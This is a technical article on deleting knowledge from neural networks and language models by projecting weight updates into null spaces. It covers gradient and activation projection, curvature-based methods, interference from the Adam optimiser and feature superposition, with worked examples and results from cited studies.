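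*PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) gives this proof by induction. The proof does not assume small steps, a wide network or constant gradients. The retained activations stay the same throughout the deletion, so an engineer can compute them once and reuse them at every step.

A network with two weights shows how the guarantees differ. Let the output be b · a · x, with a = b = 1 and a retained input x = 1. The output's gradient with respect to (a, b) is (1, 1), so gradient projection permits the step (0.1, −0.1). This changes the output from 1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A step ten times as long is also permitted, but it changes the output to 2 × 0 = 0, so the network completely forgets what it retained. Covering the same distance as the first step in ten equal steps, and recomputing the gradient before each, reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.001.

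The activation condition rules out all of these steps because the activation entering each layer is 1, so Δa and Δb must both be 0. The exact guarantee therefore excludes some harmless changes, such as doubling a while halving b. Belieni and colleagues make the general point that the condition is sufficient but not necessary to prevent interference.

Belieni and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for language models. They use it to protect earlier deletions from later ones, but the mathematics is the same for any protected set. Their version has three requirements:

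- The projection must apply to the final weight change. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's step separately, so projecting the gradient before Adam processes it does not guarantee that ΔWh = 0. Weight decay after the projection also breaks the condition.
- Training may change only weight matrices that the projection constrains. Word embeddings, biases and the scaling factors in normalisation layers must stay frozen.
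- The protected directions must include every activation entering every layer for the protected example. In a language model, that means the activations at every word piece of the text.

### Computing the null space

For each layer, a method needs the null space of the retained activations, which consists of the input directions they do not use. It collects the activations as the columns of a matrix H and applies singular value decomposition, H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U that go with nonzero singular values are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span all the retained activations. If U_r contains just those columns, the null-space projector is

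P = I − U_r U_rᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The method then replaces the layer's gradient G with GP. Every retained activation h lies in the span of U_r, so Ph = 0 and the weight change −ηGP leaves the layer's response to h alone.

In a layer with one output and a single retained activation (4, 3), U_r is the column (0.8, 0.6), and the projector is

P = [0.36, −0.48; −0.48, 0.64]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying the forget gradient (3, 4) by P gives (−0.84, 1.12), as before. For a single linear layer with one output, the two kinds of projection are identical. They separate once layers are stacked.

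A method can find the unused directions without storing every retained activation. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) uses the fact that H and the square matrix HHᵀ have the same unused directions. If HHᵀu = 0, then uᵀHHᵀu = ‖Hᵀu‖² = 0, so u is at right angles to every retained activation. The method can therefore add hhᵀ to a running total for each activation h and then discard h. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) finds the unused directions from the eigenvectors of the same matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the total has about 17 million entries, regardless of the size of the retain set.

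### Gradient Projection Memory

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduced an influential method of this kind. After each task, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) passes a random sample of training examples through the network and decomposes the activations entering each layer into orthogonal directions. It stores just enough of these directions to account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. During the next task, GPM removes each gradient's components along the stored directions. Afterwards, it adds any important new directions to the memory.

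The gradient for one example is an outer product with the incoming activation, so one direction in activation space represents all the gradients that share it. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing a direction takes 4,096 numbers, while storing a gradient takes about 17 million. On shuffled MNIST, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD.

GPM also forgot less than OGD. After training on ten shuffled versions of MNIST, GPM had lost an average of 3 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, while OGD had lost 14. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, GPM's measured forgetting was zero to two decimal places, but each task had its own final layer, which training on the other tasks could not change. Deletion from a language model is closer to the MNIST test, where all tasks shared one final layer.

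The 3 points do not contradict the exact theorem, because GPM did not meet the theorem's conditions. On MNIST it kept 95% of the squared length in the first layer and 99% in the others, leaving the remaining directions unprotected. Raising these percentages reduced interference, which Saha and colleagues measured as ΔW times the old activations, but it also leaves less room for learning. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' test, GPM forgot little at both learning rates, unlike OGD. This fits the theory, because the activation condition does not depend on how far the parameters move.

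### When no update is left

If the forget gradient lies entirely inside the protected span, projection reduces it to zero. With gradient projection, this means that, to first order, any step that changes the forget loss also changes some protected output.

The obstacle is stronger with activation projection. If a forget example's activation h_f is a combination of retained activations at every layer, such as h_f = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂, where h₁ and h₂ now belong to two retained examples, then ΔWh_f = 0.5ΔWh₁ + 0.5ΔWh₂ = 0. The forget example is then protected too, so no permitted weight change can alter its output, whatever the loss function or step size. Belieni and colleagues note that this can happen at a layer that still has free directions, because those directions do not help if the forget set does not use them.

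The directions left free for updates also run out as more knowledge is retained. When Saha and colleagues trained a network on five unrelated image collections, GPM closed off 78% of the gradient space. In a language model, a layer with 4,096 inputs has no exact null space left once the retained text supplies 4,096 independent activations. A few hundred short answers could supply that many, since each token produces one activation. Practical methods therefore use approximate null spaces, which protect the retained activations less completely.

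Wide layers can also help, because they give the forget set more dimensions in which to differ from the retain set. Suppose the retained activation is (4, 3, 0) and the forget activation is (3, 4, 5). Projection removes most of the forget gradient's first two components but keeps all of the third, so 54% of its squared length remains. Without the third component, 8% would remain. Zhou and colleagues report that projection did not systematically slow deletion in their language models. This suggests that much of their forget gradients lay outside the span they protected, though a narrow protected span could also explain the result.

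### The average, each example and unseen neighbours

The projection that needs the least computation protects only the average loss on retained data. An earlier continual learning method kept the loss on each old task from rising. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaced this with a constraint on the average loss over stored examples, which takes a single inner product. *PURGE* (2026) applies the same idea to deletion and proves that one step does not raise the average retain loss, apart from an error proportional to the square of the step size η.

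The average retain loss can stay the same while the losses on individual examples change substantially. Suppose the retain gradient (4, 3) is the average of two examples' gradients, (8, 0) and (0, 6). The projected step computed earlier, 0.01 × (−0.84, 1.12), lowers the first example's loss by 0.067 and raises the second's by the same amount, which is more than three times the 0.0196 rise in the forget loss. Projecting the update away from both gradients would prevent this, but they span the whole two-parameter space, so no update would be left.

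OGD and activation projection protect each example separately, though they preserve the original model's output even where retraining would have changed it.

Projection only partly protects neighbours outside the retain set. A neighbour's activation at a given layer is the sum of a part inside the protected span and a part h⊥ orthogonal to it. The weight change ΔW has no effect on the first part, so it changes the layer's response to that activation by ΔWh⊥. If h⊥ is zero at every layer, the neighbour is fully protected even though it is not in the retain set. Otherwise, its activations can change, and later layers may amplify the change. According to Belieni and colleagues, even paraphrases of a protected example can fall outside the guarantee.

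Projection can shift damage onto a neighbour. The input (1.76, 4.68) from the earlier example and the retained input (4, 3) overlap equally with the deleted input (3, 4). Each method in the table below moves the output for the deleted input by 0.25 in a linear model.

| Method | Retained output moves by | Unseen neighbour's output moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Projection away from the retained input | 0 | 0.48 |

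The neighbour's output moves twice as far with projection as without it. With only two parameters, projection leaves one direction for the update, and the neighbour happens to depend heavily on that direction. A large network has many more directions, so the effect could be much smaller or absent, but a perfect score on the retain set would not rule it out.

Abbana Bennani and colleagues prove a bound for unseen examples, but only for those drawn from the same distribution as an earlier task, such as new photographs of the same classes. For OGD, the bound omits a forgetting term that appears for ordinary training, but it still includes a term that sums contributions from every task and grows with the residual left to learn in each. Deletion creates large residuals by design, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. It also does not apply to a subject missing from the retain set.

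*BARRIER* (2026) protects regions of activation space instead of selected points, to cover more unseen cases. It uses interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of values, to preserve a layer's response throughout each region. A neighbour whose activations fall inside a region could be protected without appearing in the retain set. However, the engineer still has to choose regions large enough to contain the neighbour and small enough to exclude the knowledge to be deleted.

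## Why does the guarantee weaken in a large transformer?

In a large transformer, retained text usually uses every input direction at least slightly, so projection can only approximately preserve the retained outputs. The remaining damage depends on how far the update moves the weights, how sharply the loss curves, how well the retain set represents the model's other knowledge, and which optimiser applies the update. Researchers have derived bounds for some of these effects, but the bounds limit average damage over retained text, not damage to a particular fact.

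### Curvature near a minimum

A well-trained model is usually close to a minimum of its retain loss, where the gradient is almost zero. Keeping an update at right angles to that gradient rules out one direction at most, and the loss can still rise because it curves. To second order, an update Δθ changes the retain loss by

g_r · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the loss curves in each direction. If the model already fits the retained input (4, 3) exactly, half the squared error has the Hessian [16, 12; 12, 9]. The slope term is then zero, so the curvature term accounts for the whole rise of about 0.03 in the retain loss calculated earlier.

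In *Local vs Global Continual Learning*, Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied this to a sequence of tasks. They assume that the network reaches a minimum on each task and that successive solutions lie close together. Learning a new task without forgetting then requires an update in the null space of the average Hessian, which contains the directions along which none of the old tasks' losses curve. Such directions seem to be common, since in a toy network with 18,000 parameters the rank of the average Hessian grew more slowly than the number of tasks.

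OGD meets this condition if one part of the Hessian is negligible. For each retained example, the Hessian is the sum of two terms:

- The Gauss–Newton term is JᵀBJ, where J lists the gradients of the outputs and B is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. An OGD update satisfies JΔθ = 0, so this term does not contribute.
- The residual curvature is the slope of the loss with respect to each output, times the curvature of that output in the parameters. OGD does not control it.

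Lanzillotta and colleagues neglect the residual curvature because the slopes are close to zero at a minimum. Cosentino measured the residual curvature and the Gauss–Newton term along 1,890 directions on an MNIST classifier. In generic directions, the median size of the Gauss–Newton term was only 0.3% of the total curvature. The total may itself have been tiny, but the result shows that the residual curvature can be the larger term even when the loss is small.

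Lanzillotta and colleagues tested how distance affects forgetting by training a ResNet-18 image classifier at several learning rates on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. Higher rates moved the parameters further. OGD stored 200 gradients, and replay stored 200 old examples.

| Learning rate | Accuracy lost with OGD | Accuracy lost with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 27.3 points | 10.4 points |
| 0.001 | 36.0 points | 11.1 points |
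| 0.01 | 41.9 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.05 | 40.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 0.1 | 37.7 points | 6.5 points |

OGD forgot least at the lowest learning rate, as the theory predicts, while replay did not get worse at higher rates. Replay recomputes the loss on old examples at the current parameters, so its information does not go out of date. But OGD still lost 27 points at the lowest rate. The distance the parameters moved is unlikely to explain all of that loss, and the 200 stored gradients probably covered too little of the old tasks.

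It is also unclear how far from a solution the quadratic approximation holds. Lanzillotta and colleagues moved the network away from its solutions along the ten sharpest directions and along random directions, and compared the rise in loss. The loss rose more along the sharp directions up to a distance of about 1,000, which they interpret as a sign that the approximation is reasonably accurate over a wide region. But if the loss were exactly quadratic, the ratio between the two rises would be constant, and the measured ratio grew with distance before it fell.

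### Projecting away from curvature

Large language models often stop training before they reach a minimum, so the slope term may not vanish either. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, avoid this problem by preserving the model's predictions instead of its loss. They measure the change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part from the change in loss:

ℓ(f_new) − ℓ(f_old) − ∇ℓ(f_old) · (f_new − f_old)

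Here f_old and f_new are the outputs before and after the update, and ℓ is the loss as a function of the outputs. For the usual next-word loss, this quantity equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The divergence's slope at the original parameters is zero whether or not training had finished, and its second-order term contains only Gauss–Newton curvature.

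Their method, CrispEdit, confines updates to directions where this curvature is low. The full curvature matrix would be far too large to store, so they approximate it separately for each layer. In this approximation, the curvature for a pair of directions is a product:

λ_in · λ_out

The first factor, λ_in, measures how strongly retained text uses the input direction, and the second measures how strongly the retained predictions respond to the output direction. A direction is therefore safe if either factor is small. Activation projection uses only λ_in, so it rules out some harmless updates. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every update in the null space of the activations also lies in the null space of the curvature. CrispEdit therefore allows more updates, but its protection is only local. Where the quadratic approximation holds, doubling an update quadruples the change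 in predictions.

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, FOPNG, which defines right angles with the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures a parameter change by its effect on the model's predictions. For a language model with the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix.

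Ikram and colleagues compared several kinds of projection on a small classifier that learned handwritten digits and then pictures of clothing, varying how much of the space each projection protected. Projecting away from the Hessian or the Gauss–Newton curvature balanced accuracy on the old and new tasks better than projecting away from the activations.

They then changed 3,000 facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model. Adam-NSCL is an older method that projects updates into an approximate null space of the activations.

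| Method | New answers given correctly | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Academic exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 73.5% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 69.3% |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 39.5% | 29.6% | 69.2% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 69.5% |

Adam-NSCL damaged mathematics and instruction following more than unprotected fine-tuning did. An approximate null space may therefore guarantee little in practice, though the methods may have differed in more than their projections. MMLU scores did not reveal the damage. The experiment also replaced answers instead of deleting them, so it does not show how CrispEdit would handle gradient ascent.

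### Many parameters, few input directions

The number of inputs to each layer limits how many unused directions are available for activation projection, even in a model with billions of parameters. A layer with 4,096 inputs has none left after 4,096 independent activations. The free share of its weight space shrinks steadily before that point, to 76% after 1,000 independent activations and 2.3% after 4,000.

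Adding outputs to the layer would not help, because each row of ΔW would still have 4,096 entries and still have to be perpendicular to every retained activation. In terms of Goldfarb and colleagues' linear model, such a layer is at the interpolation threshold even if the whole network has billions of parameters.

Gradient projection has more room because it works in the space of all the parameters at once. But a language model outputs one score for each vocabulary entry, each with its own gradient. With 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, protecting every score at about 220,000 word pieces, roughly the length of two novels, could use up the whole space if the gradients were independent.

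Different kinds of text also share many of the same directions. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Such overlap is normal in deletion from a language model, because the forget and retain sets are usually written in the same language.

### What an eigenvalue threshold guarantees

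Practical methods therefore treat directions that retained text uses only a little as if they were free. Let C be the average of hhᵀ over n retained activations. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the average squared length of the activations along uⱼ. Suppose a method confines the weight change to directions with eigenvalues of at most γ. The average squared change in the layer's output is then

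(1/n) Σᵢ ‖ΔW hᵢ‖² = Σⱼ λⱼ ‖ΔW uⱼ‖² ≤ γ ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of ΔW. The inequality holds because ΔWuⱼ is zero for every direction with an eigenvalue above γ.

For example, the retained activations (3.94, 3.08) and (4.06, 2.92) point in slightly different directions, so they have no exact null space. The eigenvalues of C are 25 along (0.8, 0.6) and 0.01 along (−0.6, 0.8). With γ = 0.01, the weights of a layer with one output can be changed along (−0.6, 0.8). A change of length 1 moves the layer's outputs for the two activations by 0.1 in opposite directions, and a change of length 10 moves them by 1. An exact null space would allow a change of any length without moving either output.

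The bound limits an average, so it can hold even when a rare fact is lost. Suppose one activation in 100,000 has a squared length of 25 and lies along a direction that no other activation uses. The eigenvalue for that direction is 25/100,000 = 0.00025, far below the threshold. A weight change of length 1 along it moves the layer's response to that activation by 5, but the average squared change is only 0.00025. Directions that encode knowledge rarely found in the retained text can therefore look unused.

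The bound also covers only one layer. If each of 31 later layers enlarged a change by 10%, the change would be about 19 times as large at the output. Later layers could also shrink it, so the guarantee for one layer does not give a fixed guarantee for the model's answers.

Methods choose their thresholds differently. According to *LibContinual* (2025), Adam-NSCL allows updates in directions whose singular values are at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. Small nonzero singular values keep interference small but don't eliminate it, although *LibContinual* describes the result as strictly avoiding interference. Gradient Projection Memory and CrispEdit instead protect enough directions to account for a chosen share s of the total. When the total is the activations' squared length, as in Gradient Projection Memory, no unprotected eigenvalue can exceed (1 − s) times the average squared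 length of an activation. In the example, s = 99% gives a bound of 0.25‖ΔW‖², which is 25 times looser than the bound from the eigenvalue itself.

How much room a threshold leaves depends on how unevenly the activations' variance is spread across directions. Cosentino studied this in Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, using Wikipedia text. In one feed-forward matrix, eight directions calculated from the weights captured 26 times as much of the activations' variance as eight random ones. The matrix has 2,048 inputs, so eight random directions capture about 0.4% of the variance on average, and the calculated ones captured about 10%. A few directions therefore carry a disproportionate share of the variance. But the threshold bound depends on the directions with the least variance, and even those may matter for particular facts.

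The null space may be too small for the update an engineer wants to make. AlphaEdit, an editing method that also confines changes to a null space of the activations, added most of the 3,000 new facts in the Llama experiment, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 73.5% to 45.5%. Ikram and colleagues attribute this drop to a threshold so loose that the supposed null space was a poor approximation of a true one.

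### Bounds on the worst permitted update

Cosentino extended the analysis from one layer to the whole network. Let S be the set of update directions that a method permits. Its drift radius ε(S) is the largest first-order change in the retained outputs that an update of length 1 in S can cause:

ε(S) = max √(average over x of ‖J(x)Δθ‖²), for Δθ in S with ‖Δθ‖ = 1

J(x) contains the output gradients for the retained input x. ε(S) is zero if every permitted update is orthogonal to all of these gradients, but approximate projection leaves it above zero.

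Cosentino proved two bounds for a model whose retain gradient is close to zero. For a small enough ρ, S contains an update of length ρ that raises the retain loss by at least

(μ/2) · ρ² · ε(S)²

apart from an error of order ρ³. Up to an error of the same order, no update in S of length ρ or less can raise the loss by more than

(β/2) · ρ² · ε(S)²

The constant β is the greatest curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, which is at most ½ for the usual next-word loss. The constant μ comes from an assumption that any update that moves the retained outputs also meets a proportional amount of curvature:

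ΔθᵀHΔθ ≥ μ · average over x of ‖J(x)Δθ‖²

In the example with two retained activations, the only permitted direction moves each output by 0.1 per unit of length, so ε(S) is 0.1. If the model fits both outputs exactly and the loss is half the squared error, then μ and β are both 1 and the bounds are equal. An update of length 1 raises the average loss by 0.005, and one of length 10 raises it by 0.5.

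For a language model, the two constants can differ greatly. When a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that answer's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. The same small drift therefore raises the loss about 250 times less for the confident prediction, and the upper bound greatly overstates the increase. The lower bound can also fail. Adding the same amount to every output score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an update that did only this would move the outputs in a direction where the loss has zero curvature. If S contains such an update, no positive μ satisfies the assumption.

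The upper bound has a more serious gap, because its proof leaves out the residual curvature. On MNIST, the Gauss–Newton term's median size was about 5% of the total, even in the directions Cosentino's own method permits. The bound is therefore useful for designing a method, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on damage.

Neither bound predicts what a typical update will do. If S has 1,000 dimensions and there is one retained output, an update in a random direction causes, on average, a thousandth of the worst squared drift. A deletion update follows the gradient of the forget loss, so its direction isn't random. If the forget set is close to the retained knowledge, the update may point much nearer to the worst direction, but the theorem gives no estimate of how near.

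Experiments support the link between drift and forgetting. Cosentino's method, PLATE, writes each weight change as BAQᵀ and trains only A. Q limits the change to input directions that the layer's existing weights use least, and B selects outputs whose weights largely duplicate those of others. On MNIST, Cosentino replaced Q with random directions or with the most heavily used ones, keeping the number of trained parameters the same. Drift on the old task, measured by KL divergence, rose from 0.009 to 0.076–0.113, and forgetting rose from 0.20% to 1.5–2.4%. Replacing B had almost no effect on either. When Qwen2.5-3B learned Middle English, random input directions also doubled or tripled its drift on modern English.

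### Wider networks and changing features

OGD's guarantee also requires output gradients that stay constant during training. Very wide networks can satisfy this requirement, but Graldi and colleagues found that width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier, meaning that the gradients stay closer to constant.

In the neural tangent parameterisation, a network's features change less during training as the network gets wider. The maximal update parameterisation adjusts the output scale and learning rate so that the features change by a similar amount at any width. On CIFAR-10 split into tasks, widening networks with the neural tangent parameterisation reduced the share of what they had learned that they later forgot, but widening them with the maximal update parameterisation did not.

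Graldi and colleagues also varied the strength of feature learning from nearly 0 (the lazy regime) to 1. The final average error was lowest at about 0.1, whatever the width. Above that level, forgetting rose sharply, as described earlier, and extra width did not help. When the network learned all the classes together, by contrast, both stronger feature learning and greater width reduced the error. The changes in features that improve ordinary learning can therefore also make a network more likely to forget old tasks.

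This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2022 that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and colleagues found in 2023 that this benefit disappears with longer training. When Graldi and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment, they found that longer training and fairly large learning rates made the neural tangent kernel change more. The wider networks probably forgot less because short training kept them close to the lazy regime.

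A large parameter count therefore does not ensure that OGD's guarantee holds. A short deletion run with small steps may stay close to the lazy regime, but a long run of gradient ascent probably won't. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers trained from scratch, and pretrained language models could behave differently. Graldi and colleagues cite earlier work that found scale reduced forgetting in pretrained models but not in models trained from scratch.

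Changing features also affect activation projection. Unless the protection is exact, the retained activations drift, and a projector calculated at the start gradually stops matching them. In their small image experiment, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the projector whenever the parameters had changed by more than 25%. An engineer who still has the retain set can do the same during a deletion, though this takes more computation.

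### Protecting from a sample

A small retain set can make a layer's null space look larger than it is. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 1,000 activations leave at least 3,096 independent directions unused, but other text may rely heavily on those directions. Adding more retained text shrinks the apparent null space without changing the model, so a large null space may only mean that the sample was small.

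Rare subjects are the most likely to be missing from a random sample of passages. If a subject appears in one passage out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing nothing on it.

Ikram and colleagues varied the number of reference samples in CrispEdit from 10 to 100,000. General abilities held up well with as few as 100 samples, but removing the projection greatly harmed them. This suggests that a small sample is enough to find the directions that mathematics, instruction following and other common abilities share. The experiment gives little information about rare facts, because its tests do not cover them.

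If no retained data are available, PLATE can estimate the protected directions from the weights alone. In Qwen2.5-3B, this worked far better than chance for most of the matrices that Cosentino examined. But for the value projections, which produce the information that attention passes between word pieces, 32 estimated directions captured slightly less of the activations' variance than 32 random ones.

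### Adam can undo the projection

Projecting a gradient before Adam processes it does not guarantee protection, and most language model training uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the first step, these two quantities are almost equal in size, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by about the step size η.

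In the two-parameter example, the projected forget gradient is (−0.84, 1.12), which is at right angles to the retained input (4, 3). Adam turns it into the step η(−1, 1), which changes the retained output by −η and the deleted output by +η. Without projection, Adam's step would be η(1, 1), which also moves the two outputs equally far, so projecting the gradient does not improve the ratio of unwanted to wanted change in this example.

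*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that this problem caused catastrophic forgetting when networks learned a series of games. The paper's remedy is to project Adam's output instead of its input. In the example, Adam receives the original forget gradient and produces the step η(1, 1), which the projection turns into η(−0.12, 0.16). This step doesn't change the retained output and still moves the deleted output by 0.28η. Projecting the output also meets Belieni and colleagues' requirement that the projection apply to the final weight change.

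Adam can also cancel the protection when a method removes only part of the gradient along protected directions. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that removes a share α. Once Adam's averages have settled, the smaller gradients also shrink the denominator of its update, which multiplies the effective learning rate in those directions by 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.5, the predicted factor is 2 and the measured one was 2.14, so the higher learning rate offsets the halved gradient. The calculation treats a protected direction as a single parameter, but real ones usually mix many parameters, so the cancellation may be incomplete.

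Hu and colleagues trained a 256-million-parameter language model on eight kinds of text in turn. They also built a harder sequence in which the gradients of successive tasks overlapped more. Higher scores mean more forgetting.

| Method | Ordinary sequence | High-overlap sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Adam-NSCL | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| FOPNG | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Replay of 0.5% of old data | 9.8 | 11.6 |
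| Hu and colleagues' repair | 9.1 | 9.4 |

In the high-overlap sequence, the two projection methods forgot almost as much as the unprotected model. The repair takes the direction of each step from the projected gradient and Adam's denominator from the original gradient. It also weakens the projection as overlap increases. Without this weakening, the repaired method scored 14.1, worse than the unprotected model.

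Another experiment kept the projected gradient in the numerator and changed only the denominator. As the effective learning rate in protected directions rose from 1 to 2.11 times its proper value, forgetting rose from 9.1 to 11.0. This is good evidence that the rescaling does harm, but the rescaling is not the whole explanation, because the repair also reduced forgetting by 0.9 with an optimiser that has no such denominator.

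The high-overlap sequence was much harsher than ordinary text, with the overlap between successive stretches of training exceeding 0.5 in 70% of cases, compared with 2.6% in the natural sequences. Deletion may be closer to the high-overlap sequence when the forget set and the retained knowledge concern the same subject. Hu and colleagues did not test deletion. A repair that weakens protection as overlap grows might work less well when the update contradicts what the model already knows.

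## What changes when features are stored in superposition?

A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all orthogonal, so no weight change can delete one feature and leave every other feature unchanged. The unavoidable harm to most features is tiny, because a large space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions. Related features can lose much more, and experiments on small artificial networks suggest that weakly stored features with strongly stored neighbours are most at risk.

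### Why the overlaps cannot all be zero

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_k w_k

The directions w have length 1, and the numbers a are the strengths. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if k exceeds m, some features must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

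A short proof in the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives the least possible overlap. Put all the inner products w_i · w_j into a k × k matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to k, but at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of m numbers that add up to k must total at least k²/m, and this total equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting k for the diagonal leaves at least k(k − m)/m for the overlaps between different features. The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one, which gives the Welch bound:

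largest |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((k − m) / (m(k − 1)))

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. Random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, which is close to the bound. But the largest overlap among their roughly five billion pairs would be about 0.1.

### What is left for an update

The smallest example has three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. Its magnitude equals the Welch bound of 0.5, so no other arrangement can make the largest overlap smaller. Suppose a deletion must change a layer's response to feature 1 by one unit.

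| Update | Change for feature 1 | Change for feature 2 | Change for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along w₁ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Protecting feature 2 exactly | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Protecting features 2 and 3 exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting feature 2 moves its share of the damage onto feature 3 and doubles the total squared change. If features 2 and 3 are both protected, no update is possible.

Suppose a network stores 100,000 features in a 4,096-dimensional space. Deleting one feature without affecting the others requires a weight change ΔW that satisfies ΔWw_j = 0 for each of the other 99,999 feature directions w_j. Those directions will normally still span the whole space, in which case ΔW must be zero.

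An update can still choose the input direction that disturbs the other features least. If it must change the response to feature i by 1, the smallest possible total of squared changes to the others is

1/ℓ_i − 1, where ℓ_i = w_iᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹w_i

and F has the feature directions as its columns. The values of ℓ_i always add up to m, so the smallest totals average at least k/m − 1. This is 0.5 for the three features in a plane, matching the first row of the table, and about 23.4 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Spread evenly, a total of 23.4 would move each feature's response by only 0.015. But the bound does not require an even spread, and a few related features could take most of the harm.

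### The cost of erasing a direction

A deletion can also remove a direction u from the activations themselves, by replacing h with h − (u · h)u. A feature w whose cosine with u is c then becomes w − cu. A later layer that reads this feature along w now receives a signal of 1 − c² instead of 1.

For a random feature, c² averages 1/4,096, so erasing one direction removes about 0.02% of its signal. A related feature with a cosine of 0.5 loses a quarter. Some concepts in language models span several dimensions, according to studies that Shi and colleagues review, so erasing one direction may not remove the whole concept. Erasing 200 perpendicular directions removes 200/4,096 of a random feature's signal on average, or about 5%. That loss would affect every subject, though it might change only the answers the model was barely getting right.

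Protecting the related feature leaves part of the target in place. The erased direction must then be perpendicular to the related feature, and the best such direction removes only 1 − c² of the target's signal, where c is the cosine between the two features. When c is 0.5, either the related feature loses a quarter of its signal or the target keeps a quarter.

In the extreme case, two features lie in opposite directions on one axis, so removing the axis removes both. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies such pairs in a toy model that compresses many features into a small hidden vector. Instead of removing the axis, the researchers trained the model to stop reporting one feature while still reporting the others. In models with this arrangement, restoring a saved bias, a constant in the readout, made the suppressed feature detectable again. The training had therefore preserved the other feature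 by disabling a readout, which left the unwanted feature in the model.

### How sparsity softens the overlap

Most features are absent from most inputs, and overlap causes no confusion between features that never appear together. A layer that reads feature i along its own direction receives

w_i · h = a_i + Σ a_j (w_i · w_j)

where the sum runs over the other features present. If 50 random features are active at strength 1, their combined noise is typically √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. If all 100,000 were active, it would be about 4.9 and would swamp the signal.

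A nonlinear readout can remove some of the remaining noise. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in opposite directions on a single axis, each present with probability p. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reads both correctly unless both are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs when p = 1%. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

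Sparsity protects less against a weight change, because the change stays in place when the deleted feature is absent. If an update along the target's direction changes the layer's response to the target by 1, an input containing only a related feature with a cosine of 0.5 shifts the response by 0.5, even if the two features never occur together. If 50 unrelated features are active instead, the shift is typically about 0.11. A threshold in the next layer might filter out a shift of 0.11, but probably not one of 0.5.

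*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends this reasoning to people, places and other entities in language models. It counts two entities as superposed when their internal representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. Trying to delete one then also disturbs the other.

### Fading, rotation and misaligned readout

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) describe catastrophic forgetting as a change in the vectors that encode individual features. A feature vector φ_i has a direction and a length, and the length gives the strength of the encoding. Its allocated capacity measures how much of the layer it has to itself:

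C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so C_i is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and lower for one that overlaps any of them. Each of the three features in the plane has a capacity of 2/3. Shi and colleagues note that the capacities add up to at most m, so 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions have an average capacity of at most 0.041.

Training on something new can harm a feature in three ways:

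- **Rotation towards other features** increases overlap and lowers the capacity of the features involved.
- **Fading** shortens the vector. If feature 1 in the plane shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 0.67 to 0.33, while that of each neighbour rises to 0.76. A feature that overlaps nothing keeps its full capacity until it vanishes.
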